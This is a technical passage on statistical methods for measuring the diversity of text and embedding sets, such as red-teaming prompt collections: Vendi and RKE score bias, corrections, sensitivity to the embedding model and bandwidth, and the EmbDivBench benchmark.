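The bound for the RKE score limits the error in 1/√RKE rather than in the score itself, so it is consistent with the worked case. A sample score of 445 and a true score of 3,072 differ by only 0.03 on that scale. With 20,000 samples and a true score of 384, the expected sample score is 377, but the theorem guarantees with 95% probability only that the sample score will exceed about 61. The bound for the Vendi score is looser. At 768 dimensions and 5,000 samples, it allows an error of about 22 in the log of the score, although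 that log cannot exceed 6.6. The theorems show how the error shrinks as the sample grows, but the bounds are too loose for a developer to use them to choose a sample size.

Ospanov and Farnia computed the scores on increasingly large samples of photographs from ImageNet, using 768-dimensional embeddings. With cosine similarity, the Vendi score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images. It also converged quickly on 3,072-dimensional embeddings of paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries. This result is encouraging for text, but these paragraphs probably have a concentrated spectrum. A red-teaming set with thousands of unrelated subjects could need more samples.

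With a Gaussian similarity function, the Vendi score was still growing considerably at 20,000 samples for images, text and video. The RKE score nearly converged with fewer than 10,000 samples under either similarity function. At the Gaussian width used for the country paragraphs, two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a Gaussian similarity of 0.57, and two with a cosine similarity of 0 have 0.06. Gaussian similarity corresponds to vectors with infinitely many entries, so the embedding dimension d does not cap the score, and new texts can keep adding directions.

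Computing the Gaussian Vendi score exactly for n samples requires an n by n matrix, and the amount of computation grows as n³, so researchers usually stop at about 20,000 samples. A reported score may therefore reflect the sample size at which they stopped. Cosine similarity does not have this limit, because the score can be computed from a d by d matrix instead, where d is the embedding dimension.

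### Truncation

Ospanov and Farnia propose a truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues. They divide the sum of the removed eigenvalues equally among the t that remain, so that these again sum to 1, and then take the exponential of the entropy as usual. They prove that this score converges with on the order of t samples for any similarity function. In their tests with a Gaussian similarity function and t = 10,000, the score levelled off soon after 10,000 samples.

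However, the truncated score converges to a different quantity. It cannot exceed t, and it does not depend on how many directions the removed part of the spectrum covered. With t = 10, set B from the previous section falls from 19.45 to 5.35. The set with ten common kinds of attack and a rare eleventh falls from 10.33 to exactly 10, because the procedure divides the rare kind's share equally among the common ones. This is a serious drawback if the developer wants to notice rare kinds of attack.

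Truncation also leaves the usual cosine score unchanged when t is at least d or at least n, because it then removes no nonzero eigenvalues. With t = 10,000, the truncated score of 520 Gemini embeddings equals the ordinary score and has the same bias.

A developer who uses a fast approximation of the Vendi score may be reporting a truncated score without knowing it. Ospanov and Farnia show that this is what two such approximations estimate: the Nyström method, which uses t rows of the similarity matrix, and FKEA, which uses t random features. Developers who use either method should therefore report t.

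### Diversity error in generative models

Farnia and colleagues used these results to ask whether image generators are less diverse than real data. They drew five random subsets at each sample size, up to 20,000 images, and averaged the Vendi scores of real and generated images at equal sizes. The real images scored higher throughout. In their full comparison on ImageNet, the real images have a Vendi score of 2,534 and an RKE score of 36.8, while the highest model scores are 2,280 and 34.1. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, the real images score 513 and 14.5, while the highest model scores are 344 and 10.8. Because the sample sizes match, the estimator's bias alone cannot explain these gaps.

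They suggest that the training data may be part of the cause, since a finite training set also has lower entropy than the distribution it came from. To test this, they trained the image generator StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, on half of it and on a tenth. The output's Vendi score fell from 2,203 to 1,432 to 255, and its RKE score fell from 31.3 to 20.8 to 15.0.

Estimator bias explains very little of the large drop in the RKE score. If the true RKE score is about 37, a random training set of 100,000 images has an expected score of 36.99. The smaller training set was almost as diverse as the larger one by this measure, yet the model's output was less than half as diverse. Overfitting is a more plausible explanation. The experiment is good evidence that training on less data reduces a generator's diversity, but it only weakly supports the claim that entropy bias in the training set is the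 cause.

### How other scores change with size

Mean pairwise distance gives an unbiased estimate of the source's mean distance at any sample size if it excludes pairs that match a text with itself, because any two different texts in a random sample are a random pair from the source. Rao's version, which includes the self-pairs, is 0.2% too low for 520 texts and 5% too low for 20. Small samples are still noisy. With 20 texts, each one appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so one unusual prompt affects a tenth of them.

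Entropy estimated from n texts in K fixed categories is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n). *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) uses 25 clusters for its cluster-based measures. With 25 clusters, the effective number of clusters would be about 2% too low for 520 texts and 11% too low for 100. The bias becomes severe when there are nearly as many categories as texts. In one case that Farnia and colleagues simulate, with 16,384 equally likely categories, 20,000 draws give an expected effective number of only about 10,200. The formula assumes fixed categories, but K-means fits its centres to each sample. Fitting the clusters once, on a large separate pool, keeps them the same across samples.

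The log-determinant changes in the opposite direction. For uniform directions in 3,072 dimensions, its expected value is about −1.6 for 100 texts and −47 for 520, so the larger sample looks less diverse. Each new vector lies partly in the space that the earlier ones span, and the log-determinant adds a negative term for that overlap. In 384 dimensions, the similarity matrix for 520 texts has at least 136 zero eigenvalues, which alone contribute −1,879 when ε is 10⁻⁶. A developer who switched to shorter vectors could mistake the resulting drop for a collapse in diversity.

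Some measures use only each text's distance to its nearest neighbour, which shrinks as the set grows. How fast it shrinks depends on how many dimensions the embeddings actually fill. If they lie near a five-dimensional surface, having ten times as many texts reduces the typical straight-line distance to a neighbour by 37%. If they fill 384 dimensions uniformly, going from 520 to 5,000 texts lowers the cosine distance to the nearest neighbour only from about 0.85 to 0.81.

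Nearest-neighbour estimators of entropy are designed to correct for sample size. They average the logs of the neighbour distances, multiply by the embedding dimension d, and add terms that depend on d and the sample size n. The method assumes that the density of texts is roughly constant between a text and its nearest neighbour. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so this assumption may be badly wrong, and multiplying by d magnifies the error. If every distance is 1% too long, the entropy estimate is too high by 3.8 in 384 dimensions and by 31 in 3,072. A single pair of exact copies makes the estimate minus infinity, because the distance between them is zero. This makes the method a poor choice for prompt sets, which often contain duplicates.

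### Correcting the score

For the RKE score, the remedy is to average the squared similarities over pairs of different texts only, and take 1 divided by the result. A reader who knows only the published score S and the number of texts can make the same correction:

corrected RKE = (n − 1) × S / (n − S)

For 520 texts, this correction turns 221 back into 384. It hardly matters when the score is small, since 15 only becomes 15.4, but it becomes unstable when the score is close to the number of texts. A score of 440 becomes about 2,850 and a score of 450 becomes about 3,340, so 10 points of noise in the original score changes the corrected score by nearly 500.

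*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* develops the same idea for the participation ratio of centred data. Its data form a table with P rows, one for each stimulus, and Q columns, one for each recorded neuron, and both are samples. When P, Q and the true value are large, the uncorrected ratio roughly follows

1 / (sample ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / (true ratio)

The bias comes from terms that repeat a row or column, so the corrected version averages only over terms with no repeats. Centring complicates this because some terms then involve four different rows. A small bias remains because the score is a ratio of two estimates.

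In a simulation with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected ratio stayed near 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the formula above gives an uncorrected ratio of about 29. The paper also tested hidden-layer vectors from the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and 4,096 dimensions. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, but it still roughly followed the rise and fall in dimensionality across layers. The researchers had every entry of each vector, so they only needed to correct for the sampling of sentences. The same applies to text embeddings.

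The Vendi score has no equally simple correction. In *The Geometry of Saturation*, Gupta (2026) derives a bias for effective rank that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size, but also depends on the whole spectrum. With 50 equal directions and 500 texts, the score is about 2.5 too low. Another source with the same effective rank could have a different bias, so the score and n are not enough to calculate the correction.

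These corrections assume that the texts are independent draws from a source. Hand-picked prompts violate this assumption, as do prompts from an attacker that avoids repeating its earlier attempts. If a developer selects 100 prompts whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, the corrected RKE score is infinite. The uncorrected score is the right one for describing a finished dataset like this.

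### Equal sizes and growth curves

A simpler approach is to compare sets at the same size. The developer draws many random subsets the size of the smallest set from each larger one, without replacement, and averages their scores. For the RKE score, the developer can skip the sampling. If s is the average squared similarity over pairs of different texts in the full set, then the average of 1/RKE over all subsets of size m is exactly 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × s.

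Using equal sample sizes makes the comparison fair, but it also compresses the differences between scores. At 100 texts, uniform sources in 384 and 3,072 dimensions have expected RKE scores of about 80 and 97, although the second source's true score is eight times the first's. A source with a higher true RKE score still has a higher expected score at every sample size, apart from a small error from averaging reciprocals.

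The Vendi score does not have this property. The source with a shared direction in 3,072 dimensions has a true Vendi score of 110.8, higher than that of a source that produces 100 unrelated kinds of text equally often. At 520 texts, however, the expected score is about 44 for the first source and 91 for the second. At 5,000 texts the expected scores are 95 and 99, and by 10,000 the order has reversed, at 103 and 99.5. A comparison at 520 texts would therefore describe samples of that size correctly but rank the two sources wrongly.

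A developer can check for this by plotting the score against n for random subsets of increasing size. If the curve has levelled off, more texts from the same source would probably change the score little. If it is still rising, the last value is best read as a lower limit. For the RKE score, plotting 1/score against 1/n works better, because the expected points lie on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/R. The Vendi curve has no such fixed shape, so it cannot be reliably extended beyond the data.

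### Intervals

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around a statistic. It draws n texts with replacement from a sample of n, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. It is flawed for diversity scores because drawing with replacement creates exact copies. A typical resample contains only about 63% of the original texts, and the rest of it is repeats.

The concavity argument also applies to resampling, with the original sample in place of the whole distribution, so the expected entropy of a resample is no higher than the entropy of the sample. For 520 uniform directions in 384 dimensions, the sample's RKE score is about 221 and the resamples average about 155. An interval taken from the resamples could exclude the observed score, and it would be even further from the true value of 384. Mean pairwise distance is affected much less, since its resamples average only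 0.2% below the original at this sample size.

El Karoui and Purdom found a related problem with individual eigenvalues. They used the bootstrap to estimate the variance of the largest eigenvalue in simulated, normally distributed data with 1,000 samples. When all the true eigenvalues were equal, the estimate was four times too large with 100 dimensions and up to 60 times too large with 500. The bootstrap worked well only when the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. Embeddings with a strong shared direction may meet that condition for their first eigenvalue, but not for the many small eigenvalues that determine the Vendi score.

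Subsampling without replacement avoids the artificial copies. The developer can draw half the texts, compute the score and repeat this several hundred times. For scores that behave like averages, the spread among half-size subsets is about the same as the sampling error of the full set. For subsets of another size m, the developer needs to multiply the variance by m/(n − m). Without this correction, subsets that contain nearly all the texts would give a misleadingly narrow interval, because they hardly differ from one another.

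The interval still describes the expected score at a given sample size, and the source's true score may lie far outside it. Farnia and colleagues prove that the log of the Vendi score stays close to its expected value for that sample size. With 5,000 samples from any source, the score has a 95% chance of being within about 20% of that value. In the uniform case with 3,072 dimensions, repeated samples of 520 texts would all score around 478, less than a sixth of the true value. Such an interval is useful for comparing two attackers at the same sample size, but it cannot show how diverse either would be with unlimited prompts.

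If an attacker writes ten variants of each of 50 harmful requests, the 500 prompts are not independent, so the developer should subsample whole requests with all their variants. Subsampling single prompts would usually make the interval too narrow.

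## How much does the result depend on the embedding model?

The same source of texts has a different true diversity score under each embedding model, so a larger sample won't remove the difference. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, computed the average cosine similarity of random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. It was 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with MPNet, which gives mean pairwise distances of 0.076, 0.480 and 0.889. A developer who saw only the DeBERTa result might conclude that the comments were near-copies.

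The length of the vectors cannot explain this, because all three models produce 768 numbers per text. Training is a more likely cause. DeBERTa's training involves no comparison of whole sentences, and Liu and Shu got one vector per comment by averaging its output over the words. BGE and MPNet had contrastive training, which rewards a model for giving a matching pair of texts a higher similarity than non-matching pairs. A common form of the loss is

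loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

where s₊ is the similarity of the matching pair, the sum runs over all the candidates, and τ is a constant. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. Two models can therefore be equally good at finding matching texts and still disagree about how similar unrelated texts are.

### Crowded vectors and hubs

Anisotropy means embeddings crowd around one direction, so even unrelated texts have high similarity. In Liu and Shu's data, the leading direction accounts for 92.5% of the embeddings' total squared length under DeBERTa, 52.5% under BGE and 12.6% under MPNet. This share is the largest eigenvalue of the spectrum, so crowding tends to lower the Vendi and RKE scores as well as the mean distance.

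Crowding can also change which of two sets scores higher. Suppose one model gives a pair of texts a similarity of c, and a more crowded model gives it 0.9 + 0.1c. Every mean pairwise distance shrinks to a tenth of its value, so sets ranked by this metric keep their order. Sets ranked by RKE score may not. Set A from the section on formulas, which has two unrelated prompts copied 50 times each, has an RKE score of 2.00, while a set of 100 different prompts whose similarities are all 0.55 scores 3.23. Under the crowded model the scores are 1.105 and 1.095, so set A now scores higher. The Vendi scores of the two sets fall from 2.0 and 15.4 to 1.22 and 1.47, but their order stays the same.

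Subtracting the average embedding (centring) can reverse a real effect if the vectors are then rescaled to length 1. Liu and Shu re-embedded 293 short stories from an earlier experiment in which some writers received story ideas from a language model. Under all three embedding models, stories by writers who received one idea were more alike than stories by writers who received none. After centring and rescaling, all three models gave the opposite result. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so centring left them with short vectors, which rescaling then stretched to full length. Centring without rescaling avoids the problem because it does not change the distances between vectors.

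Hubness is a related problem in which a few vectors lie near almost everything else. If 100 texts have embeddings at right angles to one another, a new text whose embedding points in their average direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each. It is still the nearest neighbour of all 100, because they have a similarity of 0 with one another. Adding it lowers the mean pairwise cosine distance only from 1 to 0.998, but it lowers every original text's distance to its nearest neighbour from 1 to 0.9. Hubs therefore matter most for nearest-neighbour scores and for filters that remove near-duplicates. A developer can look for hubs by counting how often each text appears among the ten nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is ten, and a hub's count is far higher.

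### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that some training objectives leave cosine similarities undetermined. They study linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model has an embedding for each user and each film, and it predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two. If someone triples the first entry of every film's embedding and divides the first entry of every user's embedding by three, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosine similarities between films can change.

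Rescaling the entries does change the similarities between films. Films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first entries gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a similarity of 0.8. Tripling the second entries instead gives a similarity of −0.8.

How training penalises large values determines whether it fixes the scale. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and film matrices, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues work out one case in which a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different films a similarity of exactly 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines, but they leave open whether the resulting similarities match meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, although they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

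Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the result but argues that it applies to fewer models than the original paper suggests. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, individual entries can't be stretched freely, because that would change the length. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the stretching has already changed the angles. Bouhsine says that contrastive models and the sentence-transformers family normalise during training.

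The proof has a gap, because some special sets of vectors can be stretched and still have length 1. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can become (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items, this is almost always impossible, so the conclusion is sound in practice. It also agrees with Steck and colleagues' earlier suggestion to train on cosine similarity.

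But a well-defined cosine can still be a poor measure of what a developer cares about. BGE had contrastive training, yet it gives random Reddit comments an average similarity of 0.520. The original critique is most relevant to vectors from a general language model whose training never used cosine similarity.

### Topic, style and intent

The choice of embedding model can determine the result even when each model works as intended. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) present a software tool that computes 22 diversity measures from any collection of vectors. They used it to compare 826 essays by people with 826 essays by language models on the same questions. They embedded the essays with MPNet, a semantic model, and with a style model trained to represent how a text is written, whatever its subject.

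| Measure | Human, semantic | AI, semantic | Human, style | AI, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Graph entropy | 5,539.1 | 5,538.9 | 5,369.2 | 5,319.6 |

With the semantic model, the human essays have a Vendi score only 6% higher than the AI essays, and the mean distances are almost equal. With the style model, the human essays score about twice as high on Vendi and almost four times as high on mean distance. These results are compatible because both sets answer the same questions, so a model that responds mainly to topic should score them similarly. The scores of 89.0 and 3.3 come from different models, so comparing them cannot show whether the human essays vary more in meaning than in style.

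Another of the tool's tests compared four sets of recordings of the same 327 sentences, divided among two, three, four or five speakers. With a model that embeds voices, the Vendi score rose from 12.6 for two speakers to 20.7, 24.8 and 26.5 for three, four and five. A text embedding model would give all four sets the same score, since the words are identical.

Diversity scores from the semantic model rise when a dataset mixes subjects. In the emb-diversity paper, Su and colleagues scored 1,000 lines of news, then added scientific abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text in turn, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. The Vendi score rose from 90 for news alone to 138, 179 and then 203. Part of the rise came from adding more varied sources, since YouTube text alone scored 193, but every mixture scored higher than any of its sources did alone.

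An embedding model that is sensitive to topic can hide other kinds of variety. Liu and Shu found that Reddit comments from different threads became more alike around the time of 30 major political events. This increase in similarity disappeared when they removed the leading direction in each week's embeddings, which they treat as the week's dominant topic. People were discussing the same news, but their comments were no more alike in other respects.

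Harmful intent may occupy an even smaller part of an embedding. Suppose that 1% of the squared length lies along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and that a harmful request and a harmless one match in every other respect. A classifier could separate the two perfectly, but their cosine similarity would be 0.98, a distance of only 0.02.

*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that, in three chat models, a linear classifier found structure that nearest-neighbour comparisons missed at all six layers tested. Centring the vectors hardly helped. The vectors were the models' internal activations, so this is only indirect evidence about text embedding models.

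### Length and input limits

Liu and Shu tested the effect of length by cutting each of 20,000 long comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. From the shortest version to the longest, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE. Mean pairwise distance under BGE therefore fell by 29%, even though the comments and their authors were the same. Under MPNet, average similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no clear trend. On answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the effect of length again differed between models and nearly vanished for BGE, so a developer has to measure it on the data in question.

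This matters for safety data because jailbreaks can be several times longer than plain requests. Liu and Shu propose a check that needs no new embeddings. It replaces every text with a random text of similar length from a common pool, then recomputes the score. An earlier study of the Reddit data they used had found that conservative commenters became more alike after late 2022, while liberal ones changed much less. Replacing the comments with random ones of similar length reproduced 81% of that difference. If the same check reproduced most of the gap in diversity scores between two automated attackers, the developer would have little evidence that one attacker's prompts contained more varied ideas.

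Embedding models also have an input limit. MPNet uses only the first 384 tokens, so two dialogues that share those tokens get identical embeddings, even if one ends with a request for malware. The emb-diversity tool can instead split a text into chunks, embed each chunk and average the vectors.

Averaging chunk embeddings solves the cut-off but can raise similarity. If any two chunks have a similarity of 0.5, whether or not they come from the same dialogue, the averages of five chunks from each of two dialogues have a similarity of 0.83. Chunks of one dialogue usually resemble each other more than this example assumes, which makes the effect smaller. Even so, a developer should not compare a set of averaged embeddings with a set of single ones.

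### Absolute scores and rankings

Absolute diversity scores do not transfer between embedding models, but rankings often do. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of generating scientific ideas with a language model. In some methods, several copies of the model debate before choosing an answer. Creative-MAD, the paper's own method, gives the copies different ways of thinking and shows each one the answers least like its own. The paper computes the Vendi score on sets of five outputs, so scores can range from 1 to 5.

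| Method | MiniLM | Jina | Qwen3 | BGE | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 2.54 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| Self-refinement | 2.59 | 2.29 | 2.44 | 1.69 | 1.97 |
| Voting | 2.58 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1.94 |
| Plain debate | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.36 | 1.63 | 1.89 |
| Debate with personas | 2.61 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.69 | 1.96 |
| Creative-MAD | 3.04 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 1.86 | 2.36 |

Creative-MAD scores highest under every embedding model, but its BGE score is lower than plain debate's score under any other model. The MiniLM ranking has an average correlation of 0.93 with the rankings from the other four models, where 1 means identical order.

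That average hides a reversal under Qwen3, where plain debate scores 2.356 and single answers score 2.330. This conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' argument that plain debate makes outputs less diverse. Under MiniLM, single answers score higher, but only by 0.07, and their score varies by about 0.05 between groups of runs. Creative-MAD's large lead is convincing under all five models, but the difference between plain debate and single answers is too small and inconsistent to be convincing.

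In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ranked 60 combinations of language model, dataset and sampling method by mean pairwise distance under three embedding models. The correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.98. MPNet and BGE-M3 agreed most closely, even though BGE-M3 accepts much longer inputs (up to 8,192 tokens), so the input limit seems to have mattered little here. The embedding models differed more in how well they matched an LLM judge's diversity ratings, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.67.

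Embedding models may also agree because of something they share. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared repeated answers from the same language model with answers by different people, using 23 language models and 13 languages. The language models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language under all three embedding models. The average gap in similarity was 0.200 under two embedding models and 0.143 under BGE-M3. Across the 299 pairings of language model and language, the gaps under the main embedding model correlated at 0.92 and 0.93 with those under the other two.

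The ranking of the languages was less certain. Basque always had the smallest gap, and the embedding models broadly agreed on the order of the other twelve languages, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85. A measure based on shared four-character sequences ranked those twelve differently, with a correlation of 0.38. Character overlap measures wording, so it doesn't establish which ranking is correct, but the disagreement shows why a second embedding model is a less independent check than a different type of measure.

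Other robustness checks suggest that large differences are more reliable than exact scores. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that its results held under three embedding models. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that entropy and RKE scores changed substantially with the embedding model and similarity function, but training text always scored higher than generated text. The gap was largest when the language model always chose the most likely next token.

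Like absolute scores, thresholds and reference points do not transfer between embedding models. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) therefore recalculates the upper and lower reference points of its scores for each model. A rule that treats prompts as duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.85 would be useless with DeBERTa, because even random Reddit comments have an average similarity of 0.924.

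### Kernel and bandwidth

A kernel is the function that turns two embeddings into a similarity, such as cosine similarity or the Gaussian function from the earlier sections. The width of the Gaussian kernel is also called its bandwidth, σ. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) uses this kernel to compute Vendi scores for generated web pages. For embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the formula simplifies to

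Gaussian similarity = exp(−(1 − c)/σ²)

A wide bandwidth makes all texts look alike and pushes the Vendi score toward 1, while a narrow one makes all non-identical texts look unrelated and pushes the score toward the number of distinct texts. The table shows this for two invented sets from the section on formulas. One has ten unrelated kinds of prompt with 20 copies of each. The other, set B, has 100 different prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between any two.

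| Bandwidth σ | Vendi, ten kinds copied | Vendi, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 100 |

At a bandwidth of 2, the ten copied kinds score slightly higher than set B. At a bandwidth of 1, set B scores higher, and at 0.2 it scores ten times as high as the copied kinds. A Gaussian Vendi score reported without its bandwidth is therefore incomplete, because the bandwidth can determine which set scores higher.

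A bandwidth chosen for one embedding model can also be wrong for another. With σ = 0.6, a pair at the average similarity in Liu and Shu's Reddit data would have a Gaussian similarity of 0.08 under MPNet, 0.26 under BGE and 0.81 under DeBERTa. Setting the bandwidth separately for each dataset, for example to its median distance, can hide differences in spread. If one set's distances are all half as large as another's, its bandwidth will be half as large too, and the two sets will get the same score. The developer should choose one bandwidth for each embedding model, using separate data, and use it for every set in the comparison.

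### Testing a model on labelled pairs

Before relying on an embedding model, a developer can check whether it separates texts that differ in ways that matter for the dataset. The check requires some pairs of texts that should be close together and some that should be further apart. For safety data, some of the pairs need to be deliberately difficult.

| Difference to test | Should be closer | Should be further apart |
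|---|---|---|
| Intent | "How do I kill a frozen program?" and "How do I close an app that hangs?" | "How do I kill a frozen program?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" |
| Negation | Two requests for chemicals that one should never mix | A request for chemicals never to mix and a request for chemicals to mix into a toxic gas |
| Language | A request and its translation | Two unrelated requests in the same language |
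| Encoding | A request and the same request in code | Two unrelated requests in the same code |
| Long dialogue | Different small talk before the same harmful request | The same small talk before a harmful request and a harmless one |

The developer then computes the share of comparisons in which a pair from the first group has a higher similarity than a pair from the second. A result of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A result well below 0.5 means the model mostly responds to something else, such as shared words or a shared language. With 100 independent pairs in each group, a result of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06. The pairs should come from the kind of data the developer plans to score, and the two groups should have similar lengths.

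Davey and colleagues compare answers within each language, so their results do not settle the language test. If a red-teaming set mixes languages, an embedding model that groups texts by language could make a translation look like a new attack. They also found that very small language models produced incoherent strings in Japanese and Basque, which lowered the average similarity and made the output look diverse. Encoded prompts might have the same effect, or they might all cluster together regardless of their content. It is safer to decode them before embedding and record the encoding as a separate label.

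An embedding model's purpose doesn't reliably predict how well it will do when tested against human judgments. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) used human annotations to compare embedding models for the Vendi score. Models that took only the image did best, ahead of models that also received text naming the attribute being measured. One of the best was trained to sort images into broad classes, a result the paper describes as surprising.

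If every available model fails, changing the embedded text may work better than changing the formula. *Mine, Sample, Render* removes the wording from each web page and embeds a description of its layout, so the score reflects structure. A developer comparing attack styles could similarly replace the harmful subject of each prompt with a neutral placeholder, then repeat the test on labelled pairs.

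## Do the scores rise when a dataset is made more diverse in a known way?

Adding topics to a dataset while keeping everything else the same should raise its diversity score. EmbDivBench, a benchmark Su and colleagues built to go with their catalogue of formulas, tests whether 21 measures rise with each of Stirling's three properties: variety, balance and disparity. Six measures pass on simulated vectors, but none passes on real text.

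### How EmbDivBench works

For each property, Su and colleagues build a sequence of five datasets in which only that property increases. Every dataset has 10,000 items, so sample size doesn't affect the comparison. The items belong to categories, and each category belongs to a broader group.

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | 10 groups, equal shares |
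| Balance | From one category with half of the items to equal shares | 50 categories, 10 groups |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 groups | 50 categories, equal shares |

In the simulated version, the items are random vectors with 384 entries. Group centres are far apart, category centres surround their group's centre, and items are close to their category's centre. In the text version, a category is a Wikipedia topic, such as anthropology, and a group is a broader domain, such as the humanities. The items are single sentences of 100 to 300 characters, embedded with MiniLM. To keep the domains distinct, Su and colleagues added them one at a time, each time choosing the domain whose name had the embedding farthest from those already chosen.

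The 21 measures fall into four families. Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance, combine the distances directly. Geometry-based measures, such as the log-determinant, describe the size or shape of the cloud of vectors. Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi and RKE scores, mostly use entropy. The two graph-based measures are graph entropy and MST dispersion, the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the texts.

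The benchmark compares the true order of the five datasets with the order of their scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. Su and colleagues repeated each sequence with five random seeds. A measure passes if its average correlation is at least 0.9 for all three properties and varies little between seeds.

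### Simulated vectors and real sentences

On the simulated vectors, six measures pass: mean pairwise distance, the log-determinant, the Vendi score, the RKE score, DCScore and graph entropy. A few others have strongly negative correlations for some property, so they fall as diversity rises.

On Wikipedia sentences, nearly every measure does worse. The log-determinant's correlation for disparity drops from 1.00 to 0.24. The average correlation for mean pairwise distance roughly halves, and Vendi, RKE and graph entropy all beat it on each of the three properties. These are the best measures from each family, averaged over the three properties:

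| Measure | Family | Average correlation on text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph entropy | Graph | 0.88 |
| Cluster inertia (squared distances from texts to their cluster centres) | Geometry | 0.85 |
| Average distance to the nearest neighbour | Distance | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Distribution | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.88 is slightly lower than you would get by swapping one pair of neighbours in every sequence of five, and 0.77 is slightly lower than you would get by swapping two separate pairs. These measures usually get the broad order right, but they do not reliably rank two datasets with similar diversity.

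No measure responds to one property alone, so a developer can't tell from a higher score what has improved. This matters when the properties move in opposite directions. Adding a few examples each of many rare topics raises variety but lowers balance, so the score could rise or fall.

Disparity is the hardest property for the metrics to detect on both kinds of data. Mean pairwise distance probably has particular trouble because only 8% of pairs change from related topics to unrelated ones between the first and last datasets in the disparity sequence. If related topics have an average similarity of 0.15 and unrelated topics 0.05 (both figures are invented), the mean distance rises by only 0.008. A rise of 0.01 in the average similarity between domains would more than cancel this. Such a rise is plausible because the selection procedure picks the most distant domains first, so later ones fall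 between those already chosen.

The variety sequence also changes only 8% of pairs, from sharing a topic to having different topics in the same domain. The balance sequence changes many more, with about 27% of pairs sharing a topic in the most skewed dataset and 2% in the most even one. This fits the finding that, on text, the measures generally track balance better than variety.

### Other dimensions and embedding models

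Su and colleagues repeated the simulated tests with vectors of 256, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 entries. Vendi, RKE, DCScore and graph entropy passed at every size. Mean pairwise distance failed at 256 and 1,024, and the log-determinant failed at 2,048.

They also embedded the Wikipedia sentences with two much larger models, Qwen3 and E5. Disparity is still the hardest property, and graph-based measures still do best on average. Most measures do better with Qwen3 than with MiniLM. One possible reason is that Qwen3 also supplied the embeddings of the domain and topic names, so the chosen domains were already far apart in its embedding space.

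Individual measures vary more across embedding models than the families do. Mean pairwise distance tracks variety and balance poorly with MiniLM and fairly well with Qwen3. With E5, it tracks balance very well but still tracks variety poorly. Graph entropy's correlation for disparity is 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3, and its average over the three models is 0.61, below the 0.70 for MST dispersion. With an embedding model trained on writing style, the measures do not track the number or mix of topics, as one would expect.

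Su and colleagues advise researchers to stop using mean pairwise distance and, if no single property matters most, to use graph entropy, with Vendi as the next choice. Their case against mean pairwise distance is fairly strong, since it performs poorly even on some of the simulated data. The evidence for choosing graph entropy over Vendi is weaker because it comes from only one kind of text. Vendi also took only about 3% as long to compute.

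### How far the results carry over

Wikipedia's categories are an imperfect stand-in for meaning. For example, "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are closely related but belong to different domains. One of the researchers also checked 750 sentences and found that 134 of them (17.9%) did not match their topic. A sentence about where an inventor studied electronics was labeled "Prisons" because prisons use the inventor's metal detectors.

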